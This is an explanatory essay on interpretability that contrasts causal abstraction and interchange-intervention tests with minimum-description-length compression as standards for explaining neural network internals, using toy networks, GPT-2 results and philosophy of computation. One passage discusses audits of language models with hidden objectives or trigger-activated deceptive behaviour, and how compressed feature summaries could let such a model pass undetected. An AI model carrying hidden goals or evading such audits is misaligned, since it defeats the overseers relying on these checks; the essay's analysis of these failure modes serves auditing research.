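# Causal abstraction versus description length as tests of an interpretability explanation

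## Two ways to judge an explanation of a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. The people who train a network can print out every weight and still not know how it gets from a question to an answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense researchers already have all the causal facts, down to each multiplication. They still lack a version that a person can understand.

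An explanation of a neural network is a simplified version of it and can be wrong, so researchers need a way to test it, but they disagree about which test to use. Under one standard, an explanation succeeds if it correctly predicts what the network does when someone changes its internal states. The formal version is causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple causal model and a network respond in matching ways to matching changes. Under the other standard, an explanation succeeds if it describes the network or its internal states accurately in few bits. This standard applies minimum description length (MDL), the principle of preferring the hypothesis that minimises the total bits needed to describe the hypothesis and then the data given the hypothesis. The two standards often favour the same explanation, but they can rank two explanations in opposite orders, as a network with only two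 internal numbers can show.

### Activations and interventions

A network computes in stages, or layers. The input $x$ enters at the bottom, and each layer applies its own function to whatever the layer below produced:

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big).$$

An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. In a language model, each position holds one token (a word or piece of a word) of the text, and the last layer's activation determines a probability for every possible next token. Many of these experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, because it takes little compute to run. It has 12 layers, and each activation between them has 768 numbers.

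These numbers sit in a computer's memory, so a researcher can read any of them, replace it with a different value, and run the remaining layers on the altered state. Nobody can do this to a brain or the weather. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that interpretability researchers have exact measurements and perfectly repeatable experiments but still struggle to understand neural networks.

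An intervention sets an internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe a well-known example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that an internal state representing Texas preceded the answer "Austin". To check, they suppressed the Texas state and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The internal states came from a substitute network trained to imitate Haiku, which weakens the result somewhat, but the answer came from Haiku itself and could have been different.

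Finding information in an activation is much easier than showing that the network uses it. A common way to find it is to train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Good enough instruments could make this possible, but the pond does not use the word. To show that a network uses information, they turn to the interventionist account of causation, on which $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while everything else stays fixed.

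### Activation summaries

People can learn very little from a list of 768 numbers, so researchers look for an activation summary. This is a shorter stand-in for the activation, in numbers or words, from which they can approximately rebuild the original. They usually get one with an autoencoder, a network made of an encoder that turns the activation into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into an activation.

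The most common autoencoder in interpretability is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, which are fixed patterns across the activation's numbers. It rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of these directions in varying amounts. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives typical figures for a published GPT-2 SAE, which has about 25,000 directions in its dictionary and uses about 65 of them for any one token. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that make it most active. Other autoencoders use English text as the code.

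Reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt activation $\hat a$ lies from the original $a$, usually as squared distance. Researchers often convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar a \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many inputs. Always guessing $\bar a$ scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. The GPT-2 SAE above scores 0.93. Standard SAE training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the number of active directions small, and neither term refers to the network's output.

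### A worked example

Suppose a network has an activation of two numbers, $a = (u, v)$. Across inputs, $u$ and $v$ vary independently, each with mean 0, and their variances are 9 and 1 respectively. The remaining layers output $v$, so $u$ has no effect on the output.

If the summary can hold only one number, one option is to keep $u$. Because $u$ carries no information about $v$, the best guess for $v$ is its average, 0, so the rebuilt activation is $(u, 0)$. The average squared error is the variance of $v$, which is 1. The total variance is 10, so the FVE is $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$. The other option is to keep $v$ and rebuild $(0, v)$, which gives an error of 9 and an FVE of 0.1.

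| Summary keeps | Rebuilt activation | Activation variance retained | Output variance retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $(u, 0)$ | 90% | 0% |
| $v$ | $(0, v)$ | 10% | 100% |

Each summary uses one number. If accuracy is measured by squared error in the activation, the summary that keeps $u$ is better by the compression standard, and no other weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ would retain more of the variance. This summary is a true and good short description of the activation, but it gives no information about what the network will output.

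The causal standard favors the other one. Suppose one input has activation $(4, 1)$, so the output is 1, and another has activation $(-2, -1)$. If we copy $u$ from the second input into the first, the activation becomes $(-2, 1)$ and the output is still 1. If we copy $v$ instead, the activation becomes $(4, -1)$ and the output flips to $-1$. A simple model in which $v$ drives the output predicts both results, while one in which $u$ drives it gets both wrong. In this network $u$ is causally idle, meaning that it is present in the activation but changing it does not change this output.

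The reconstruction ranking also depends on the scale of the numbers, which can change without affecting what the network computes. Suppose an engineer multiplies $v$ by 10 and divides the weight applied to it by 10. The network still computes the same function, but $v$ now has variance 100, and a summary that keeps it retains 100/109 of the total, about 92%. This reverses the reconstruction ranking of the two summaries, although every intervention on the corresponding quantities has the same result as before.

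A defender of the compression standard can reply by measuring accuracy differently. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend within some tolerance, which can apply either to reconstruction error or to the change in the model's prediction loss. If accuracy is measured by errors in the output, keeping $v$ is best under both standards in this example. The rule for which errors count is called the distortion measure, and someone has to choose one before "short and accurate" picks out a summary.

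### Real networks

The example matters more because GPT-2, unlike some trained networks, doesn't keep most of its variance in the directions it uses. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer, and that holding both at their average values doesn't worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions, which hold about 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 29.3 to 269. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports similar damage in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping only eight directions with about 95% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

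Quemy's result has two limits. First, he removed only the variation along the two directions and left their average in place. Earlier work set what appear to be the same coordinates to zero, which removes the average too, and this destroys the model. So the network does rely on these directions, but as a constant. Second, the pattern doesn't hold in the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, where final-layer variance is spread out and the high-variance directions are roughly the ones that matter for the output.

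Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported a similar finding about SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They took the highest-variance direction before layer 10 of GPT-2 small and, at every position after the first, replaced the activation's component along it with the component from an unrelated text. The model's output distribution barely changed (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, where 0 means identical), less than for any of the other top 30 directions. An ordinary SAE still reproduced this component faithfully. It also had a cluster of 593 dictionary entries pointing partly away from that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had 2.

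A high FVE does not rule any of this out. In Delisle and Tan (2026), *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the single largest direction. That direction accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance, so the score depends almost entirely on reconstructing it. Delisle and Tan do not claim that the direction is idle, but the arithmetic is the same as in the two-number example, where recovering only $u$ gives an FVE of 0.9.

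### The question

Suppose a short description of a network's activations lets us reconstruct them accurately, but changing what it describes would not change the network's output. Does the description explain anything? More generally, is it enough for an explanation to be short and accurate, is it enough for it to be causally correct, or must it be both?

Judging an explanation only by its length, or only by how well it predicts the effects of interventions, quickly runs into problems. A zip file is shorter than the original data and reproduces it perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that having the file may not help anyone understand the data better. A complete list of the network's weights and operations predicts the result of every intervention, but that list is what people wanted explained.

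Few researchers defend either answer without qualification. Ayonrinde and colleagues want explanations that are accurate and concise, but they also require that a reader can understand each feature separately. Geiger and colleagues want causal explanations, but only ones built from concepts that people can follow. Ayonrinde's later work with Jaburi draws on both answers, tying understanding to compression and defining mechanistic interpretability as a search for causal explanations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) scores an explanation's faithfulness and description length separately. Researchers still disagree about which requirement an explanation can do without, and what must be added to the one that remains.

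The two tests may differ partly because they judge explanations of different things. Ayonrinde and colleagues set out to explain activations, while Geiger and colleagues set out to explain why a model makes the predictions it does. In the two-number example, $u$ is most of the explanation of the activations but no part of the explanation of the predictions. These different aims cause problems only when people confuse them, but people often treat a result about activations as a result about behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against this inference: an SAE needs good reconstruction scores to be useful, but the scores do not imply that its features explain any particular behaviour.

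Auditors, who inspect a model before other people rely on it, may be tempted to take this step. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes recent audits of models with hidden objectives or with deceptive behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. These audits test whether auditors can find the cause using behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools. If $v$ carried the hidden objective, an auditor who relied on the 90% summary would find no trace of it and might pass the model. If $u$ carried something that looked alarming, the same auditor would raise a false alarm, since deleting $u$ would not change the model's behaviour. A causally complete account with a billion parts would not help either, because it would be as unreadable as the weights the auditor already has.

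A related failure can occur when the SAE has found the right direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial network whose features he knew in advance. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 dictionary entries that matched a true feature never became active when that feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 never did. An auditor watching such an entry would read zero and conclude that the feature was absent. These counts come from a toy network, and a small check on GPT-2 found one such entry among seven matches.

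People further from the research are less likely to notice the gap. Šekrst and Geld, writing about plain-English summaries, worry that a regulator who has read that a tool reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat its output as testimony, and the absence of anything incriminating as grounds to clear the model.

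## Causal abstraction and the interchange-intervention test

A regulator or auditor can ask for evidence that a network works the way a readable summary suggests. Causal abstraction defines what it means for the network to work that way and provides a test for it. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others developed it for neural networks, and Geiger and colleagues set out the whole theory in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2025. They warn against "just-so" stories, which may sound sensible but have no connection to what happens inside the model.

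### A task with an obvious algorithm

Their main example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, and the answer is True if the two pairs are either both equal or both unequal:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

So $(a,a,b,b)$ and $(a,b,c,d)$ give True, while $(a,a,b,c)$ gives False. Psychologists use versions of this task to test whether animals and infants can recognise a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed, but pigeons so far have not.

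An obvious way to solve the task is to check whether the left pair is equal ($E_1$) and whether the right pair is equal ($E_2$), then check whether $E_1 = E_2$. A network that gets every answer right might do this, but it might instead have memorised a table of answers or use a method nobody has thought of, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. The algorithm above is a causal model with seven variables: $E_1$, $E_2$, the four inputs and the output. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its neurons (the individual numbers in its activations), and its weights fix the mechanisms.

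An intervention on a causal model $\mathcal M$ replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant. The model $\mathcal M_i$ is the result of intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal M_i)$ denotes the values that all its variables then take.

Comparing a simple model $\mathcal H$ with a network $\mathcal L$ requires an alignment map, which assigns parts of the network to each variable of the simple model. In the most basic kind, each variable $X$ of $\mathcal H$ has a set of neurons $\Pi_X$, disjoint from the other sets, and a function $\pi_X$ that converts the values of those neurons into a value of $X$. The map ignores neurons outside these sets. Together, the functions $\pi_X$ give a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the simple model, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model.

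$\mathcal H$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal L$ under this alignment map if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. In words, a researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the simple model. Both routes have to end in the same place. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so the condition also requires the two models to agree on ordinary inputs.

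Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network by hand that meets this condition. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum $p = h_1 + h_2$ is therefore the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and is 0 exactly when the left pair is equal. The sum $q = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the right pair. The remaining layers compute

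$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big),$$

and the answer is True when $y = 0$. If only one pair is equal, then one of $p$ and $q$ is 0 and $y$ is slightly positive. If both pairs are equal, $y$ is 0. If both are unequal, the subtracted term is larger than $|p-q|$ (unless one distance is about 200 times the other) and $y$ is again 0.

The alignment map assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $E_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $E_2$, and $y$ to the output. It ignores the second hidden layer, treats each pair of neurons as one variable, and counts every non-zero distance as "unequal". Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment map of this basic kind can be built from these same three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

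### Swapping one variable

The practical test of causal abstraction uses interchange interventions. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, and copies part of the network's internal state from the source run into the base run. The test uses these interventions because trying every intervention is impossible, and setting neurons to arbitrary numbers can put the network into states that no input produces.

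In one example, the base is $(a,a,b,c)$ and the source is $(d,e,f,f)$. The base has $E_1$ = True and $E_2$ = False, so its answer is False. The source has $E_1$ = False. Putting that value into the base makes both variables False, so the algorithm now predicts True.

The hand-built network was designed for inputs of 0 and 1, but it works just as well with the letters $a$ to $f$ coded as 1 to 6:

| Run | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
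|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base $(1,1,2,3)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | False |
| Source $(4,5,6,6)$ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Base with $h_1, h_2$ from the source | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | True |

The network's output matches the algorithm's. This case is demanding because both inputs have the answer False, so the network couldn't have produced True by carrying over either answer. To pass in general, the network needs an internal state that records whether the left pair is equal, and its later layers must combine that state with information about the right pair. An "unequal" state from $(d,e)$ must also have the same effect on those layers as an "unequal" state from any other pair.

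A different circuit, also from Geiger, Harding and Icard, fails the test even though it answers every input correctly. It has two internal variables. $D_1$ is True when the left pair is equal, and $D_2$ is the complete answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. A probe could read left equality from $D_1$ with perfect accuracy. But when $D_1$ from the source replaces $D_1$ in the base, the output stays False, where the algorithm predicts True, because $D_1$ has no causal effect on the output.

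Researchers can run this test without writing down the functions $\pi_X$ for the internal variables. They let the network's state on an input stand for the algorithm's value on that input. If the network reaches identical states on two inputs where the algorithm has different values, the abstraction doesn't hold under that alignment.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few trained networks match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts:

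$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i))\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]\Big].$$

Here $P$ is a probability distribution over interchange interventions, "out" picks the output variable, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the ordinary rate at which the network and the algorithm agree.

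Even a small task allows many swaps. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 pairs of base and source for each of $E_1$ and $E_2$. Swapping both variables at once requires a base and two sources, which adds another 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues supply code confirming that their hand-built network, which is larger than the one above, passes all of these tests. The double swaps are worth including because some wrong algorithms pass when only one variable is swapped at a time.

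An IIA score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the circuit that copies $D_2$, swapping $D_1$ never changes the output, but the algorithm predicts a change whenever the base and source differ in left equality. If they differ half the time, $D_1$ scores 50% even though it has no effect on the output. The score also depends on the choice of $P$, because a variable with no effect will score high if the algorithm rarely predicts a change for the chosen swaps.

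### Variables spread across neurons

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks usually spread each variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables, so a map that assigns each neuron to a single variable will often miss the algorithm even when the network implements it.

Suppose a network codes True as $+1$ and False as $-1$, and stores $E_1$ and $E_2$ in two neurons as

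$$n_1 = \frac{E_1 + E_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{E_1 - E_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The network's later layers recover $E_1$ and $E_2$ and compare them. The earlier base input has $E_1 = 1$ and $E_2 = -1$, so its neurons are $(0, \sqrt 2)$. The source has the opposite values, so its neurons are $(0, -\sqrt 2)$. Copying $n_1$ from the source into the base changes nothing. Copying $n_2$ flips both equalities, so the answer is still False. But if a researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, $E_1$ gets its own coordinate. Replacing that coordinate with the source's value and rotating back gives $(-\sqrt 2, 0)$, and the network answers True.

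A distributed interchange intervention uses an invertible function $\phi$ to rewrite activations in new coordinates. The researcher applies $\phi$ to the base and source activations, replaces the chosen base coordinates with those from the source, applies $\phi^{-1}$ to the result, and runs the remaining layers. The alignment map includes both $\phi$ and the assignment of coordinates to variables.

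Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this function from data. It restricts $\phi$ to an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects the axes and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. If $Q_k$ contains the $k$ columns of $Q$ assigned to a variable, $a_b$ is the base activation and $a_s$ is the source activation, the new activation is

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_b + Q_k Q_k^{\top}(a_s - a_b).$$

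Training then goes as follows.

1. Choose a layer and a number of directions $k$, and start with an arbitrary $Q$.
2. Draw a base and a source, and run the network on both.
3. Compute $a_{\text{new}}$ and run the remaining layers on it.
4. Run the same swap on the simple model, and compare its answer with the network's output using cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network puts less probability on the predicted answer.
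5. Adjust $Q$ slightly to reduce the penalty (gradient descent), leave the network's weights alone, and repeat with new inputs.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the algorithm's predictions as training targets, so a good score on the training pairs is weak evidence that the model implements the algorithm. The search may have found directions that work only on those pairs, so researchers need to test the directions on inputs not used in training.

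In a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers could not find the algorithm by assigning groups of neurons to variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal it.

A more flexible $\phi$ can let more explanations pass the test, which is not always desirable. In the earlier circuit where $D_1$ is idle, with True and False again coded as $\pm 1$, the base and the source both have $D_2 = -1$ and differ by 2 in $D_1$. Swapping along any single direction changes $D_2$ by at most 1, which cannot make it positive, so no rotation passes. A non-linear map can pass by setting $E_1 = D_1$ and $E_2 = D_1 \times D_2$. If a researcher swaps $E_1$ and converts back, $D_2$ becomes $+1$ and the circuit answers True. Under this map, "changing left equality" means overwriting the finished answer. Whether the same circuit passes therefore depends on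 which maps are allowed, and Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with no restriction on the maps, the test becomes trivial under mild assumptions.

### Results on a shared benchmark

SAEs also fit this framework. The encoder supplies new coordinates, a researcher swaps some of them, and the decoder turns the result back into an activation. An exact change of coordinates requires perfect reconstruction, which no SAE achieves, so Geiger and colleagues count SAEs as approximations. The framework lets researchers judge an SAE by the causal standard, even though its training used a different one.

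Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) ran this comparison in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and five models. In one of its two tracks, entrants submit a location in the model and a featurizer, a function that rewrites activations as features. The benchmark then intervenes on the features assigned to a variable and measures whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the raw neurons.

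DAS had an advantage here because it learns from examples of the variable it has to find, while an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since neither comes from training on the benchmark's variables. It also casts more doubt on the hope that a good compressed description will pick out the network's working parts. An SAE dictionary describes activations much more compactly than a list of neurons does, but on these tasks its features were no better than neurons for finding the variables.

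DAS now has competitors that use non-linear functions. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran an open contest on the same benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from these methods. The improvements have two possible explanations, which higher scores alone don't distinguish. One is that language models store some variables in ways that no rotation can isolate. Researchers found this in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which stored a symbol's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction. But Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no confirmed case in a large pretrained language model. The other explanation is that a flexible map can create the right output without finding anything the model already had, as in the $D_1 \times D_2$ example.

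### Other causal tests

Researchers who agree that explanations should be tested causally still disagree about which interventions to run. Causal scrubbing, proposed by Chan and colleagues in 2022, swaps activations only in ways that should not affect the network's performance if the hypothesis is right. Parts of the network with no role in the hypothesis get activations from random inputs, while parts with a role get activations from inputs on which the corresponding variable has the same value. If performance is preserved, the hypothesis passes. Researchers use the simple model only to choose the swaps and do not intervene on it.

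To test whether an abstraction is locally consistent, a researcher looks for a map from network states to values of the simple model's variables, then checks that each variable has the correct value given the variables immediately before it. This tests one step of the computation at a time and does not follow the effects of a change through to the output.

Causal abstraction and description length can give different results even for a tiny network. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality, stores its answer twice as $u_1$ and $u_2$ (each $+1$ or $-1$), and outputs their average.

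| Hypothesis | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is a copy of $u_1$ | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| $u_1$ and $u_2$ each hold all four objects, and the last step compares the left pair from $u_1$ with the right pair from $u_2$ | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The hypothesis that the output copies $u_1$ is locally consistent because $u_1$ and the output are equal on every ordinary run. It fails the interchange test because replacing $u_1$ with the opposite answer makes the average 0 instead of flipping it. It fails causal scrubbing because $u_2$ has no role in the hypothesis, so scrubbing replaces its value with answers to random inputs, which damages the output.

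The hypothesis that each number holds all four objects is false, since a single $\pm 1$ can't store them. Local consistency fails because no map can recover the objects from $u_1$. Causal scrubbing does not reject the hypothesis, because only an identical input agrees with a given input on all four objects, so no swap can change the answer. The interchange test rejects it with the same base and source as before. The hypothesis predicts True when $u_1$ comes from the source, because the source's left pair and the base's right pair are both unequal. But both stored answers are False, so the network still outputs False.

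The interchange test can also miss errors because IIA compares only outputs. A simple model can contain an invented part and still score 100%, as long as that part doesn't affect the simple model's own output. Such a model would fail both constructive abstraction, which compares all the variables, and local consistency.

How much these disagreements matter depends on what the explanation is for. Leaving out a duplicate may be harmless if the aim is to describe how the network reaches its answers on ordinary inputs. But an auditor who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about the duplicate, because setting $u_1$ to 0 in this network leaves the sign of every answer unchanged.

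### Why its holders think this is explanation

An algorithm that passes the interchange test lets us predict what the network would do in states that nobody has observed. Neither input produced the combination of left equality from $(d,e,f,f)$ and right equality from $(a,a,b,c)$, but the algorithm still gave the right answer. Geiger and his co-authors adopt James Woodward's interventionist view, in which a large part of explaining something is answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

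The predictions can also fail, and Geiger and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. They contrast this with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs near the one in question. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, even if they work differently inside. The hand-built network and the circuit that copies $D_2$ behave identically on inputs of 0 and 1, so LIME cannot distinguish them, but swapping left equality in each does.

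Unlike a probe, the interchange-intervention test shows whether a network uses the information it contains. It also shows more than ablation, in which a researcher deletes part of an activation or replaces it with an average. A drop in performance after ablation suggests that the network uses what was removed, but doesn't show how. An interchange intervention tests a specific claim about how the network uses it, because the proposed algorithm predicts which answer each intervention will produce.

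In steering, another common intervention, researchers add a fixed vector to an activation to push the model towards some behaviour. Geiger and colleagues accept that steering gives control, but argue that control alone doesn't show how the network reasons. Steering can move an activation outside the range that any input produces, and can act on a component that has the same value on every input. Interchange interventions only use values that the network reaches on some input.

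Because of this restriction, the interchange test identifies which differences between inputs the network uses, but not everything the network needs to run. Swapping a component that never varies replaces a number with itself, so the test would show no effect even if the network depended on that number completely. GPT-2's high-variance directions come close to this case, since the model relies on them mainly as a constant.

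### The argument from computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard make a broader claim, which covers brains as well as artificial networks. They ask what makes it true that a system implements an algorithm. Cognitive scientists attribute an algorithm to a child's brain, for example, when they say that the child solves hierarchical equality by comparing two comparisons.

An early account held that a system implements an algorithm if its successive states can be matched with the algorithm's. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to meet, since with enough freedom in the matching, almost any object implements almost any algorithm. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the algorithm's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to define "the same causal relations" precisely.

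1. To explain behaviour by a computation is to give a causal explanation of it.
2. Any computational model that can do this can be written as a causal model. In a Turing machine, for instance, the tape cells are variables, and holding a cell at a fixed symbol is an intervention.
3. The explanation is correct only if interventions on the system have the effects that the computational model predicts.
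4. So a system implements a computation when, after some permitted change of coordinates, the computation is a constructive abstraction of it.

Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject step 1, and the paper adopts its causal view of computation without fully defending it. Someone who thinks that a computation explains behaviour by showing which mathematical function a system computes, rather than what causes what, has no reason to accept the conclusion. But the argument has considerable force for interpretability, because researchers there usually claim to have found how a network produces its output, which is already a causal claim.

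In the same account, an internal state represents something when it meets three conditions taken from earlier work by Harding. The state must carry information about the thing represented, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The variable $E_2$ meets all three. It tracks whether the right pair is equal, the last step depends on it, and setting it to False when the pair is equal produces a wrong answer. The idle $D_1$, taken as a variable in its own right, carries information that the system doesn't use, so it fails the second condition.

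Error is harder to account for in a trained network. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and so gets some answers wrong. The natural description is that it runs the equality algorithm but misrepresents that pair. However, a more complicated algorithm, with an exception for that pair, would match the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no internal mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, partly because it may predict better. Causal match favours the algorithm with the exception, so preferring the simpler one requires another criterion.

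They also separate implementation from good explanation. Their definition of implementation is deliberately permissive, and they accept that some true statements about what a network implements will explain very little. They think a good explanation should be a guide to new cases. If a child has learned the general algorithm using shapes and faces, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, if it can tell the arrows apart. Failure would show that the original explanation was too broad. They cite similar evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that causal variables located with linear maps helped to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. In one task, a model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version gives the price in a different currency.

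This is why they focus on simple and general algorithms. The principles that let a person describe a task briefly may be similar to those that let a learner generalise from limited examples. They cite evidence that both people and neural networks learn in ways that fit the minimum description length principle. In their view, brevity helps us judge which causally correct explanations are worth having, but it can't make up for a failed intervention.

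## Description length and explanation as compression

Under the compression standard, an explanation can succeed by being short and accurate, without first passing a causal test. Its premise is that a description can be both only if it captures a pattern in the data, and that finding patterns is a large part of understanding something. *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2025) goes further, claiming that "to understand is to compress". The standard also has a practical advantage, because researchers need only a network's activations to measure how far a dictionary compresses them, whereas an interchange intervention requires a hypothesis about which variables the network computes.

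### Two-part codes

Suppose we want to send 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 with 20 exceptions. Sending them one at a time takes 1,000 bits. We could instead send the rule "alternate, starting with 0", followed by the positions of the exceptions. Each position takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take about 200. If the rule takes 50, the whole message takes about 250.

This is a two-part code. The first part states a hypothesis $H$, and the second describes the data with the help of $H$. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, says to choose the hypothesis that minimises

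$$L(H) + L(\text{data} \mid H),$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) notes that this sum automatically trades the complexity of a theory against its fit. A vague hypothesis leaves most of the work to the second part of the message, while a very detailed one makes the first part long.

The same trade-off guards against overfitting, which means treating random noise as part of the pattern. Suppose 22 points come from a quadratic curve plus noise. A degree-ten curve will fit them more closely because it has 11 coefficients instead of 3. Under a standard approximation for $n$ points, each coefficient takes $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, so the 8 extra coefficients take about 17.8 bits. Sending the errors takes $\tfrac n2 \log_2(\text{average squared error})$ bits, plus a constant that is the same for both curves. By fitting noise, the extra coefficients typically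 reduce the average squared error from 19/22 of the noise variance to 11/22, so the errors take $11\log_2(19/11) \approx 8.7$ fewer bits. The degree-ten message is therefore about 9 bits longer, and the quadratic is the better choice under MDL. The quadratic will usually predict new points better too, because their noise will be different.

A length in bits means little without a stated code. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses the term "crude MDL" for two-part codes designed without a single guiding principle, and says that early practical applications often used codes made up case by case. The simplest codes used for SAEs are crude in this sense, so a difference of a few bits between two SAEs may come from the code.

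### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that MDL describes what understanding is, as well as how to learn. He compares a logic teacher with a student who has just crammed for an exam. The student might be able to recite more facts, including a 30-step derivation the teacher has never memorised. But the teacher can rebuild the derivation from some basic facts and rules, while a student who forgets one step is lost. Wilkenfeld thinks that understanding logic consists in being in the teacher's position. On his account, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description length.

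Some kinds of compression don't seem to improve understanding. For example, a person could notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a quick rule for that run and memorise the rest. Wilkenfeld replies that people can hardly ever store a proof this way, and that his account concerns compression that people can use. He says something similar about systems of logic that use a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which have fewer basic parts than ordinary systems but are harder for most people to understand. In both cases, understanding depends on whether a person can unpack the description, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

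This invites the objection that usefulness alone accounts for understanding in the theory. Wilkenfeld answers that real understanding extends to new cases, so the ratio between what a person stores and what they can produce must matter. This is a good reason to include compression in an account of understanding, but it does not show that a short description is sufficient.

Wilkenfeld also denies that understanding always requires knowledge of causes. Mathematicians understand proofs, which have no causes. People may understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly through one of its effects, the start of the First World War. Some causal facts, such as the pull of Mars on Wilkenfeld as he typed his paper, are irrelevant to anything we want to know.

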